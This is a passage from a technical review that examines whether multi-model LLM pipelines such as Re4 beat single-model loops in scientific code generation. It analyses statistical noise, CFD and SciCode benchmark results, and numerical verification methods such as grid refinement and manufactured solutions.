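This calculation also somewhat understates the uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the usual error bars on simulated results and found them too narrow when data are scarce. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. At a success rate of 0% or 100%, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain.

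That case occurs often in Re4. After the second revision, all three Programmers are at 100% on both the Poisson and the Helmholtz equations. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, including the Wilson interval, which gives sensible ranges even near 0% and 100%. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the Wilson interval is 76% to 100%, and for 9 in 9 it is 70% to 100%.

The Hilbert percentages probably count methods rather than programs, because a rate of 57% can't be a share of eight runs. Each program tried several methods on the matrix, and Cheng and colleagues pooled the methods from all runs when they broke the results down. Methods in the same program were written together, follow one plan and often share code, so they may well succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the eight runs provide only eight independent observations, and the standard error on the difference between GPT-4.1-mini's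 gain and Gemini's is 20 to 30 points. The 46-point difference is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

Cheng and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model selects each token, to zero. Repeated runs still gave different results, as the rates between 0% and 100% show. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same effect in 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. At temperature zero, the score varied from run to run with a standard deviation above 1.5 points, because the computers that serve the models don't behave identically each time. Attempts began to diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and each difference then changed what the model read next.

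Even on large benchmarks, detecting small differences takes repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that each agent needs about nine passes through a whole benchmark to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. One pass through SWE-bench Verified has 500 attempts, about seven times the 72 attempts in 12 runs on each of Re4's six equations.

### Repeated attempts without a Reviewer

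Most of the headline gains are gains in execution success, and a Python interpreter can measure that without any Reviewer. A much simpler system could call the Programmer repeatedly, run each program, and keep the first that finishes and returns numbers. The single-pass rates in the table allow a rough estimate of how it would do. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of six succeeds is

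1 − (1 − p)⁶

A full Re4 run makes six model calls. Six independent attempts by a single model would average about 84% over the six equations for GPT-4.1-mini, 89% for Gemini and 91% for DeepSeek-R1. Re4 reached 87%, 84% and 82% respectively. On this measure, repeated attempts by one model would probably have done about as well as the whole pipeline.

Six single passes would have used no more tokens than Re4, at least on Burgers' equation with GPT-4.1-mini. They would have used about 12,600 tokens of input and output, while the Programmer's three calls in Re4 used about 12,900, not counting the tokens used by the Consultant and the Reviewer.

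The estimate is noisy because it is calculated from the single-pass rates, some of which are based on one success in eight runs. It also covers only whether a program runs. A system that keeps the first program that runs does not make that program more accurate, and it cannot choose between two programs that both run but give different results.

Repetition is also less promising where a single pass never works. GPT-5-mini produced no working cylinder program in 11 attempts, and neither GPT-4.1-mini nor DeepSeek-R1 solved the Hilbert systems in a single pass. These problems provide the best evidence for Re4's division into roles, since the plans and feedback seem to have led the models to programs they rarely or never wrote unaided. But this evidence doesn't favor using different models, because GPT-4.1-mini made the largest of these gains, from 0% to 57%, with itself as Consultant and Reviewer.

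### What happened to accuracy

Cheng and colleagues report gains in accuracy as well as programs that run. The mean relative L2 error fell between the first draft and the second revision in 16 of the 18 combinations, often by half or more.

| Mean relative L2 error: first draft → second revision | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini-2.5-flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.058 → 0.023 | 0.041 → 0.031 | 0.070 → 0.030 |
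| Sod shock tube | 0.13 → 0.061 | 0.064 → 0.070 | 0.17 → 0.046 |
| Poisson | 0.044 → 0.019 | 0.035 → 0.015 | 0.041 → 0.015 |
| Helmholtz | 0.049 → 0.037 | 0.034 → 0.026 | 0.045 → 0.028 |
| Lid-driven cavity | 0.42 → 0.057 | 0.27 → 0.099 | 0.30 → 0.18 |
| Unsteady Navier–Stokes | 0.29 → 0.19 | 0.021 → 0.021 | 0.24 → 0.020 |

These averages cover only successful runs. If newly repaired programs tend to be less accurate than the rest, as Cheng and colleagues argue, the average error would have fallen further without them, and the programs that already ran improved more than the table suggests. But the table could overstate the benefit of the review if some inaccurate programs stopped running after a revision and dropped out of the average.

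The mixed pairs didn't consistently reduce the error more or less than the single-model loop either. Measured by the geometric mean of the six ratios, which treats a halving and a doubling as equal and opposite, the error fell by 58% in the single-model loop with GPT-4.1-mini, and by 32% with Gemini and 67% with DeepSeek-R1 in the mixed pairs.

The final errors are more favourable to mixing models. A mixed pair had the lowest error on four of the six equations, and GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest on the other two, Burgers' equation and the lid-driven cavity. The gap was widest on the unsteady Navier–Stokes problem. All three Programmers had a 63% execution success rate there, but GPT-4.1-mini's mean error was 0.19, about nine times that of the other two. Cheng and colleagues traced this partly to runs that became executable only at the last stage and handled the pressure badly, producing physically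 impossible flows.

One possible explanation is that a model fails to notice its own mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 is a better example of this than Gemini, whose low final error came from its first draft: it was already 0.021 before any review. DeepSeek-R1's error fell from 0.24 to 0.020 after GPT-4.1-mini reviewed its work. Its success rate also rose, from 50% to 63%, so the error did not fall because fewer successful runs were counted. It is unknown whether DeepSeek-R1 would have improved as much by reviewing itself.

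The earlier version of the paper states that the multi-model system outperforms single models on every measure. The latest version is more careful and notes that accuracy does not improve steadily from stage to stage.

### Did the Reviewer correct a habit?

Cheng and colleagues also argue that models differ in which numerical methods they prefer, so a Reviewer that uses a different model might challenge a poor choice. On the Sod shock tube, for example, Gemini consistently chose a time-stepping method called forward Euler, but it shifted towards more accurate methods after GPT-4.1-mini's review.

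Forward Euler assumes that the rate of change at the start of each time step holds for the whole step. Halving the step roughly halves the accumulated error. Higher-order methods, such as the Runge–Kutta family, evaluate the rate several times within a step and combine the results. With a second-order method, halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter, as long as the solution is smooth. A reviewer therefore has good reason to object to forward Euler in a solver for gas flow.

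But Gemini's mean error on this task did not fall. It stayed at 0.064 after the first revision and rose to 0.070 after the second. Programs that failed after the first revision but worked after the second could account for the whole rise. Gemini's success rates at the three stages were 58%, 42% and 75%, which are consistent with 7, 5 and 9 successes in 12 runs. If the five programs that worked after the first revision kept their average error of 0.064, the four that joined them would need an average error of only about 0.078 to raise the mean to 0.070.

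By the same reasoning, the figures contain no evidence that the better time-stepping made any program more accurate. The best single results don't show an improvement either. After two revisions, Gemini's most accurate program for the shock tube had an error of 0.058, compared with 0.036 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.023 for DeepSeek-R1. This is probably because the gas has a jump in density and pressure, which a grid smears over several cells however accurately the program advances in time. If that smearing causes most of the error, a better time-stepping method changes little.

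The change of method also made the code more likely to fail at first. Gemini's execution success rate on the shock tube fell from 58% in the first draft to 42% in the first revision. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues explained that the Reviewer had moved the Programmers towards higher-order schemes, which are more accurate in principle but harder to program without crashes or NaNs. GPT-4.1-mini's rate also fell when it reviewed itself, from 83% to 67%. Both rates recovered in the second round. Since the drop occurred with and without a second model, the pressure towards more elaborate methods seems to come from review in general, or from GPT-4.1-mini's tendencies as a Reviewer.

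The experiments don't show whether Gemini would have given up forward Euler after reviewing its own code, which is the question that matters for the argument. A fresh prompt asking a model to find numerical weaknesses may be enough to make it criticise a method it chose by default.

The results on Burgers' equation weakly support the argument. Among the programs that Cheng and colleagues inspected, those by Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini kept the first-order upwind scheme after review, whereas DeepSeek-R1's used a second-order one. The Reviewer therefore left in place a weakness that the same model had as a Programmer, though it objected to forward Euler elsewhere. We would expect this if a reviewer challenges only the habits it doesn't have. However, the weakness may have been too small to matter, since GPT-4.1-mini's programs had a lower mean error on this equation (0.023) than DeepSeek-R1's (0.030).

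## Results from simulation agents and scientific coding benchmarks

The Re4 experiments do not show whether review by a different model helps more than review by the same one. Researchers have tested other scientific-computing systems on more problems, sometimes over 100, but none of the results below isolates the effect of using different models. In almost every run, one model filled all the roles. The tests do show how much review helps, which faults it repairs, and whether a system needs separate roles.

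CodePDE is the method most similar to Re4. One model writes a solver in Python, and if the program crashes or returns non-numbers, the same model tries to repair it. After up to four rounds of debugging, the share of bug-free solvers rose from 41.9% to 86.2%. The comparison is between a single pass and a debugging loop that uses only one model.

Re4's own single-model loop went from 41% to 87%, but the resemblance to CodePDE's result is a coincidence, since the two systems solved different problems with different models. Re4's figure also includes the effect of the Consultant's plans and of exactly two forced revisions, while CodePDE doesn't debug a solver that already runs and allows up to four rounds for one that keeps failing. CodePDE can also use measured errors, which Re4's Reviewer mostly lacks.

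In CodePDE, the model fixed about three quarters of its own crashes without help from another model, so this result is a baseline for judging mixed-model pipelines. Repeated attempts alone would have produced some of that gain. If every problem were equally hard, five independent attempts would produce at least one working solver 93% of the time, though the real figure would be lower because failures cluster on the hard problems.

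Running many candidate solvers takes a lot of compute when each one is a large simulation, so PDE-SHARP filters them before running any. In the method Wan and colleagues describe, one model analyses the equation in stages and generates the candidates. Three judge models then read the programs, shortlist some, and patch those, using numerical feedback if it is available.

Like majority voting, this design draws several samples, but it uses judges instead of a fixed rule to select among them. Using different models as judges might help, since a judge that shares the generator's misconceptions could discard correct programs. But three copies of the generator's model could also serve as judges, and only a comparison between the two kinds of panel would show whether using different models matters.

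### What a Reviewer repairs in fluid simulations

SwarmFoam, the system with six roles for the fluid dynamics program OpenFOAM, completed 21 of 25 test simulations with Gemini-2.5-flash in every role. When Yang and colleagues switched off its Reviewer, the pass rate fell by 60 percentage points and token use fell by 31%. Both versions used the same model, so the test measures the value of the Reviewer's correction loop.

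*Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on 110 OpenFOAM cases. The system has agents that plan the files, build the mesh, write the input, run the simulation, review errors (the Reviewer) and draw the results. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every role, the share of cases that ran successfully was 45% to 57% without the Reviewer and 86% to 88% with it, depending on the other settings.

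The Reviewer increased token use by 6% to 26%. It could call for up to ten rounds of correction, but in three of the four settings the average was below one, and in the fourth it was 1.87. A complete second attempt at every case would have roughly doubled token use. Feeding back an error message therefore uses far fewer tokens than starting again, at least when the message points to the faulty file.

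The Reviewer contributed less when the first drafts were better. In one pair of settings, the agent that wrote each file could also consult the related files it had already written. At temperature zero, this raised the rate from 48.2% to 56.4% without a Reviewer, but only from 86.4% to 88.2% with one. The gain from review shrank from 38 to 32 points because fewer inconsistencies were left to repair.

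Both papers count a simulation as a success if it runs to the end, even if the flow is wrong. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test, in which a simulation has to run and also come close to a reference solution. It includes FoamBench Basic, with 110 variations on OpenFOAM's tutorial cases, and FoamBench Advanced, with 16 cases that experts wrote from scratch.

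The threshold for a "close" solution is loose. It allows a normalised mean squared error of up to 10%, which is the square of the relative L2 error, so a solution with a relative L2 error of 0.31 passes. Most of the final mean errors in Re4 were below 0.1, however.

Somasekharan and colleagues tested Foam-Agent and the older MetaOpenFOAM with and without each system's Reviewer. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for every role, and both versions could look up similar cases.

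| System and test set | Measure | Without Reviewer | With Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam-Agent, Basic | ran | 37.3% | 83.6% |
| Foam-Agent, Basic | ran and accurate | 20.0% | 33.6% |
| Foam-Agent, Advanced | ran | 18.8% | 62.5% |
| Foam-Agent, Advanced | ran and accurate | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| MetaOpenFOAM, Basic | ran and accurate | 0.9% | 13.6% |
| MetaOpenFOAM, Advanced | ran and accurate | 0% | 12.5% |

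A single pass, with neither a Reviewer nor access to similar cases, gave an accurate result in 4.5% of the Basic cases.

The Reviewer mostly repaired crashes. On the Basic set, adding it raised the number of simulations Foam-Agent completed from 41 to 92, but the number of accurate simulations rose only from 22 to 37. The share of completed simulations that were accurate fell from 54% to 40%.

We should expect this from a Reviewer that works from error messages. In one Advanced case, the prompt gave the positions of two square obstacles, and Foam-Agent still built the wrong geometry. OpenFOAM can run on the wrong geometry without an error, so the log may contain nothing for a Reviewer to act on. A different model reading the same log would have the same problem.

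In AI CFD Scientist, a system described by Wan and colleagues, a model that reads images reviews the rendered flow. It detected 14 of 16 planted failures that checks on the solver had missed. To be useful, the model must also accept sound simulations, and a test with planted failures does not measure this. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of inspecting images.

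### One general coding agent instead of several roles

Several groups in 2026 gave the whole simulation job to a general coding agent, a program that lets one model read and edit files, run commands and react to the output. This is a single-model loop without separate roles, so if it works as well as a team of agents, dividing the work into roles adds little.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Foam-Agent 2.0 and MetaOpenFOAM on 30 OpenFOAM tasks. All three ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-flash. The score combines the similarity of the files to a reference (70%) with the share of required files present (30%).

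The plain coding agent scored 0.681, Foam-Agent 0.516 and MetaOpenFOAM 0.379. Most of the gap comes from missing files. The coding agent wrote every required file in all 30 tasks, Foam-Agent in 19 and MetaOpenFOAM in 10.

This comparison is unfair to the multi-role systems in two ways. First, Ho and colleagues could run them reliably only in a "lint-only" mode, which checks files without a full simulation. Foam-Agent's Reviewer, which accounts for much of that system's success, therefore lacked the simulation errors it normally uses. Second, the plain agent cost $1.36 for the 30 tasks, against $0.30 for Foam-Agent and $0.17 for MetaOpenFOAM, so Foam-Agent could have attempted each task four times for less money. The score is based on the text of the files and does not measure whether the flow was accurate.

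Ho and colleagues then added four aids to the coding agent: a search tool for documentation, a short reference sheet, a validator that the agent could call, and a script that stopped it from finishing while required files were missing or invalid. The best combination scored 0.870. The script alone raised the average score by 0.168, and none of the other aids changed it by more than 0.007.

They also compared the agent with people on GEOS, a simulator for underground flow and rock mechanics. A geoscientist who was new to GEOS took about three hours to write the input for a fairly easy problem and scored 0.931 for similarity to the reference. The agent with two of the aids scored at least 0.90 in about five minutes. But the aids barely reduced errors from wrong values. On 17 GEOS tasks, each run three times, a wrong value was the main fault in 12 of the plain agent's 51 attempts and in 11 with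 the same two aids.

In *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on nine FoamBench Advanced cases that resemble OpenFOAM tutorials. With the model MiniMax-M2.1 and the agent's standard prompt, four of the nine simulations finished. When the researchers instead prompted the agent to copy the most similar tutorial, change as little as possible and repair the first error in the log, all nine finished and seven met the benchmark's accuracy limit.

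Foam-Agent got 4 of the 16 Advanced cases right in the tests by Somasekharan and colleagues. The coding agent would be ahead even if it had failed all seven cases outside this group. But it ran on a newer model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, and Xiao and colleagues did not run a multi-role system alongside it, so its lead could come entirely from the model.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a better-controlled comparison in *AI-for-Science Low-Code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework*. They tested their three-agent system against the general coding agent OpenHands on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from scientific papers. Every system used GPT-4o. The results also include a single pass and Self-Debug, in which the model repairs its own code.

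| GPT-4o on ScienceAgentBench | Solved, basic prompt | Solved, with expert knowledge | Ran, with expert knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 11.8% | 10.8% | 41.2% |
| Self-Debug | 22.6% | 23.5% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 19.6% | 27.5% | 73.5% |
| Three-agent system | 26.5% | 27.5% | 87.3% |

With expert knowledge in the prompt, the general agent solved as many tasks as the three-agent system, even though fewer of its programs ran. With only a basic prompt, the three-agent system was about 7 points ahead. Separate roles may therefore help most when the user leaves out information that a planner can supply. The 2026 evidence suggests that one general agent with good instructions can match a multi-role system, but nobody has yet shown this for simulation accuracy with the same model and budget on both sides.

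### Scientific coding problems from SciCode

SciCode tests whether models can write research code in physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics and materials science. The test set has 65 main problems, each divided into a sequence of subproblems. A model solves a main problem only if its code for every subproblem passes the tests.

Raghavan and Mallick (2025) built MOSAIC, a system with four agents, for the SciCode benchmark. One agent turns solved examples into pseudocode, another plans the solution, another writes the code, and a debugger runs it and helps repair errors. The debugger fixes only errors that stop the program, such as a missing import, because SciCode provides no sample results for checking the method. Raghavan and Mallick ran MOSAIC with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using one model for all the agents in each run.

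Zeng and colleagues also tested their three-agent system on SciCode. A Task Manager plans the work and writes tests, a Solution Generator writes 20 candidate programs per round, and an Evaluator scores them. Each of the two papers compares its system with the same model running without it, so the comparison is between a single-model loop and something close to a single pass.

| Main problems solved out of 65: baseline → system | MOSAIC | Three-agent system, basic prompt | Three-agent system, expert prompt |
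|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 → 12 | 1 → 5 | 5 → 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 → 13 | 5 → 9 | 7 → 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 → 11 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 3 → 7 | 7 → 9 |

Every entry shows an improvement, but the individual gains are small compared with the noise. GPT-4o solved 5 more problems with MOSAIC, and the standard error of that difference is about 4 problems if the two sets of results are independent. The Gemini result is also doubtful because the baseline's total is given as 7 solved problems, but its scores in the five subjects add up to 10. If 10 is correct, MOSAIC gained only one problem. *No Test Cases, No Problem* (Raghavan and Mallick, 2026), a later version of the paper, gives the same totals and subject scores for the main problems.

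MOSAIC's gains come only partly from its roles, since its agents also learn from solved problems that the baseline isn't given. Raghavan and Mallick added the parts one by one with GPT-4o and found that the information each agent received mattered more in this test than the number of agents. Planning, coding and debugging agents raised the number of solved problems from 7 to 9. When the system also received worked examples and all the code from earlier subproblems, the number fell to 4, because the model copied irrelevant fragments into its new code. The full system, which passes on only function headings and one-line summaries, solved 12.

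The three-agent system's gains come partly from making many more attempts. With GPT-4o, its score on SciCode subproblems rose from 27.1% to 37.2% over five rounds, compared with 24.1% for the baseline. The system generated 100 programs over those rounds, 20 in each, but Zeng and colleagues did not test a baseline that chose among 100 independent samples. The advantage also shrank when the prompt contained expert knowledge. Of the nine models tested this way, five solved one or two more main problems with the system, three solved the same number and one solved fewer.

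The system chooses among its programs with a formula instead of a model's opinion. Each test has a weight, and a program's score is the weight of the tests it passes divided by the weight of all tests. After each round, the weights change:

new weight = 0.2 × old weight + 0.8 × (average score of programs that pass − average score of programs that fail)

The system gives more weight to tests that strong programs pass and weak ones fail, and less weight to faulty tests that only bad programs pass. To save computing time, it estimates the scores of some programs from their similarity to programs it has already run, and runs only the most promising ones. This screening does the same job as the judges in PDE-SHARP without using a language model.

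If the programs and the tests share a mistake, like those Hamdi and colleagues found in finite element code, the wrong programs pass the wrong tests and the formula gives both high scores. A Task Manager from another model family might write tests that expose the mistake, but Zeng and colleagues used one base model per experiment.

The results also depend heavily on the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 9 problems in Raghavan and Mallick's baseline, as many as it solved in the other paper with all three agents and an expert prompt. GPT-4o solved 7 in both cases. Prompting and scoring the same model differently can evidently matter as much as adding agents.

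In *Scalability of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Scientific Code Generation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a simple loop, in which DeepSeek-V3 writes code and criticises it, with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. With equal computing budgets, the loop did better. More complex arrangements of agents brought no significant further gain, which suggests that one round of writing and criticism provides most of the benefit. But because the loop and its comparison used different models, the result does not show how much the critic adds to DeepSeek-V3 at a fixed budget.

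The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released several stronger generations, so current models can probably beat the table's best SciCode result of 13 of 65 problems (20%). As with Re4, the gains from adding a debugger may be smaller today.

### Changing the model in every role at once

To measure the effect of mixing models, an experiment has to keep the roles fixed and change the model in only some of them. Several of these studies changed models, but always in every role at once, so their results show only which model is stronger in that system.

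Models can differ widely in how many simulations they complete. On SwarmFoam's ten text-only cases, Gemini-2.5-flash completed eight and DeepSeek-Chat five. Xiao and colleagues set four harder cases in which the agent had to build a mesh around an obstacle. MiniMax-M2.1 produced a usable obstacle in only one, while GPT-5.2 completed all four simulations. To improve accuracy over a single model, a mixture of the two would therefore have to beat GPT-5.2 used alone.

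Yue and colleagues ran Foam-Agent with GPT-4o as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they also ran a variant without the Reviewer.

| Share of 110 cases that ran | Variant without Reviewer | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.3% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 59.1% |

GPT-4o did better without review, and Claude did much better with it. If GPT-4o writes better first drafts and Claude is better at repairing them, a pipeline that used GPT-4o to draft and Claude to repair could beat either model alone, but Yue and colleagues did not test a mixture. GPT-4o's lead in first drafts is also uncertain, because Claude scored between 45% and 57% in the paper's other tests without a Reviewer. Repair involves two roles, one that diagnoses the error and one that rewrites the file, and the results don't show which one Claude does better.

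The ranking of models can also change with the information they receive. Ho and colleagues had coding agents write input for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms, and a language model graded the results from 0 to 10. Without aids, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 6.33 and DeepSeek-V4-flash 4.56. With the best combination of aids for each, DeepSeek scored 7.78 and Claude 6.89. The test had only nine tasks and one run of each, but it suggests that a model can seem weak because it lacks information. In that case, a reference sheet may be an easier fix than a second model.

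Of the work in this group of studies, the reference sheet for GEOS comes closest to a mixed-model pipeline. A different model from the one doing the tasks wrote it, using records of 18 earlier tasks. The sheet raised the average similarity score on the 17-task set by only 0.008, which is within the noise. Ho and colleagues did not compare it with a sheet written by the working model itself, so the effect of using a second model remains unknown.

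Raghavan and Mallick come closest to proposing the right experiment. They judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be the better coder and Gemini 2.5 Flash the better reasoner, and suggested giving each agent in MOSAIC the model that suits its role. They left this to future work in both versions of the paper. SciCode may also have too few problems to settle the question. The best single model solved 13 of 65, and if a mixed pipeline's results were independent of that model's, the pipeline would have to solve about 23 for the difference to clearly exceed the noise. Comparing the two systems problem by problem over repeated runs would make a smaller difference detectable.

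## Numerical checks that need no second model

Numerical analysts were testing programs for hidden mistakes long before language models existed, and most of their tests work no matter who or what wrote the code. A single model can write such a test, run it and read the result, so it doesn't need a second model to find errors that a short calculation can expose.

Roy, in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, separates *verification*, checking whether a program solves the chosen equations correctly, from *validation*, checking whether they were the right equations. He ranks four ways to verify a program, from weakest to strongest: having an expert judge whether the output seems right, measuring the error against a known solution, checking that the error shrinks on finer grids, and checking that it shrinks at the expected rate. A Reviewer that reads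 code and output, as in Re4, is closest to expert judgment, the weakest method.

### Residuals, conservation and units

Running the program exposes crashes and little else. A better check is to put the computed solution back into the equation and measure what is left over, the *residual*. For a system of linear equations Ax = b, the residual is b − Ax, which anyone can compute without knowing the true solution. But a small residual guarantees a small error only if the matrix is well behaved:

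relative error ≤ κ × relative residual

Here κ is the condition number of the matrix. For the Hilbert matrix with 12 unknowns it is about 10¹⁶, so the error can be as large as the solution itself even when the residual is as small as the computer's rounding error. Many of the Hilbert programs in Re4 used regularisation, which alters the problem slightly to make it more stable. Cheng and colleagues found that one such method gave both accurate and inaccurate results.

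A residual can also be small for the wrong quantity. Programs for incompressible flow often compute a provisional velocity u\* without the pressure, then find the pressure p that stops fluid from piling up anywhere:

∇²p = (∇·u\*)/Δt, then u = u\* − Δt ∇p

In exact calculus the new velocity has zero divergence, or no net outflow from any point. A program, however, replaces the divergence, the gradient and the operator ∇² with three separate grid formulas, D, G and L. Even if it solves the pressure equation perfectly, the divergence it ends up with is

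Du = Δt (L − DG)p

This is zero for every pressure field only if L equals DG, including at the boundaries. DeepSeek-R1's first program for unsteady channel flow ran but had a fault of this kind. It computed differences with a function that wraps around the array, so the formulas at one edge of the channel used values from the opposite edge. Cheng and colleagues recommend checking such constraints after the complete update, which here means computing the divergence of the final velocity with formulas that suit the boundaries.

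Conservation laws provide another check. If no mass enters or leaves the system, the total must stay constant, and a program can compute it at every step. This detects code that wrongly gains or loses mass, but many wrong programs also conserve the total. For example, a solver for Burgers' equation on a periodic interval keeps the sum of all velocities constant even if it omits the term u ∂u/∂x.

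Checking units takes just as little computation, and it catches faults that a good fit can hide, such as the one in DeepSeek-R1's keyhole formula. In Re4's heat-transfer task, however, GPT-4.1-mini's early formulas passed the units check but were not the Rayleigh number, the established quantity for this kind of flow. The revised search found the Rayleigh number, which fitted the measurements better.

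### Refining the grid

Roy's strongest test relies on a prediction from theory. On a fine enough grid with spacing h, the error of a numerical method is roughly a constant times hᵖ, where p is the *order* of the method. Halving the spacing divides the error by 2ᵖ, so two runs are enough to measure the order:

p = log(e_h / e_(h/2)) / log 2

Here e_h is the error with spacing h, and e_(h/2) is the error with half that spacing. A second-order method should give a value close to 2.

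Take a heated rod of length 1, insulated at the left end and held at temperature zero at the right. With a suitable heat supply, the steady temperature u satisfies

−u″ = (π²/4) cos(πx/2), with u′(0) = 0 and u(1) = 0

The exact solution is cos(πx/2), so the temperature at the insulated end is 1. The usual formula for u″, (uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁)/h², is second-order. The obvious way to model the insulation is to set the first two temperatures equal, u₀ = u₁, but that makes the slope zero in the middle of the first cell instead of at the end of the rod. A better way is to add an imaginary point beyond the end, with temperature u₁, and apply the usual formula at the end as well.

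| Cells | Largest error, mirrored point | Observed order | Largest error, u₀ = u₁ | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00206 | – | 0.121 | – |
| 20 | 0.000514 | 2.00 | 0.0612 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0.000129 | 2.00 | 0.0307 | 0.99 |

The faulty solver runs, gives a smooth curve and becomes more accurate on finer grids. With 40 cells its relative L2 error is about 2.5%, which many benchmarks would accept. But its order of convergence is 1 instead of 2, so some part of the program is less accurate than intended. The error is largest at the insulated end and falls almost linearly to zero at the other end, which suggests that the fault is in the boundary formula at the insulated end.

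The test also works without an exact solution if the program runs on three grids. The faulty solver computes temperatures of 0.8787, 0.9388 and 0.9693 at the insulated end. The first change is 1.97 times the second, which gives an order of 0.98. Re4's Reviewer could have asked the Programmer for this calculation.

A correct program can also show a low order of accuracy. Roy notes that the order falls when the solution isn't smooth or the grids are too coarse, so a correct program for the Sod shock tube would fail the test. Stopping an iterative solver too early can also distort the result. Roy recommends keeping rounding and iteration errors at least 100 times smaller than the error under study.

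### Manufactured solutions

Few realistic problems have exact solutions, and reference answers can be wrong. Wan and colleagues describe an audit of the research-coding benchmark SciCode, which found 192 defects that could cause correct programs to be rejected. These defects affected 58 of the 64 problems in the corrected release.

The method of manufactured solutions avoids this difficulty by working backwards. The tester picks a solution first, then changes the equation so that the chosen function solves it exactly. For Burgers' equation, a simple choice is u = sin(x − t). Substituting it into the equation leaves a remainder, which becomes a source term s:

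∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x² + s

s = −cos(x − t) + sin(x − t) cos(x − t) + ν sin(x − t)

The tester adds s to the program, takes the starting and boundary values from sin(x − t), runs the program on several grids and measures the order of accuracy. The flow doesn't have to be physically realistic, because the test checks only the mathematics.

Suppose the program leaves out u ∂u/∂x, the mistake that the conservation check missed. With ν = 1 and a periodic interval of length 2π, the relative L2 error of its solution settles at about 11% however fine the grid is. The observed order of convergence therefore drops to zero, which makes the mistake obvious.

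Roy advises manufacturing a solution from smooth functions whose derivatives don't vanish, and keeping the equation's terms similar in size. With the original viscosity of about 0.003, the viscous term would be roughly 300 times smaller than the others, and a mistake in it could go unnoticed on coarse grids. A vanishing derivative can also hide a mistake. In the heated rod problem, if the tester manufactures the solution sin x and sets the slope at the left end to match, the test measures order 2 despite the faulty boundary formula, because the second derivative of sin x is zero at that end.

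Salari and Knupp (2000), in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, show that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. Their blind tests also include mistakes that the method cannot expose. A passed test doesn't check options the test didn't use, and it doesn't show that the grid in a later simulation is fine enough. Roy therefore treats estimating the error of each new simulation as a separate task.

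A refinement test cannot detect that a program solves the wrong equation. A model might misread the problem, drop the term u ∂u/∂x, and derive both the program and the source term from the altered equation. The function sin(x − t) is still an exact solution of that equation, so the solver converges at order 2 and passes the test.

Language models can already do much of this work. Wan and colleagues describe an agent that generates manufactured solutions with their source terms and then runs convergence studies. They also describe FEM-Bench, a benchmark in which a model must write tests that accept a correct program and reject deliberately faulty ones.

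### Leaving the arithmetic to a solver

A related way to avoid errors is to have a language model do less of the calculation. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, tested six models on 100 problems from seven fields of engineering. Each problem involved an equation that has to be solved by repeated approximation, such as the one for the voltage across a diode. In one condition, the model gave the number directly. In the other, it wrote the equation as f(x) = 0 with a starting guess, and a conventional program applied Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces x with x − f(x)/f′(x).

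With no second language model involved, the solver cut the mean relative error by 67.9% to 81.8%, depending on the model. Mean errors ranged from 0.765 to 1.237 for direct answers and from 0.225 to 0.301 for solver-assisted answers.

Most of the improvement came from one field. In electronics the mean error fell from 5.10 to 0.35, while in thermodynamics it stayed at 0.39. Averaged over the other six fields, the error fell only about 16%, from 0.28 to 0.24. Kodathala and Vunnam attribute the large errors in electronics to the exponential in the diode equation, but for the sample problem they quote, the textbook guess of 0.7 volts is within 1% of the answer. A few very large errors may therefore account for much of the electronics average.

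The set-up also favoured the solver, because the direct prompt asked only for the answer and Newton's method stopped when it came close to the known solution, which a real user wouldn't have. Re4 and similar systems already leave the arithmetic to Python, so they have this benefit without mixing models.

Even with a solver, answers were off by about 25% on average. Kodathala and Vunnam trace the remaining error spikes to wrongly formulated equations, which Newton's method cannot correct because it only finds a root of the equation it is given.

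### A proof checker as the judge

A computer can check a mathematical proof more strictly than any numerical result. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines for the proof checker Lean in 11 days. All the agents ran on one internal research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and Lean checked whether each proof was valid.

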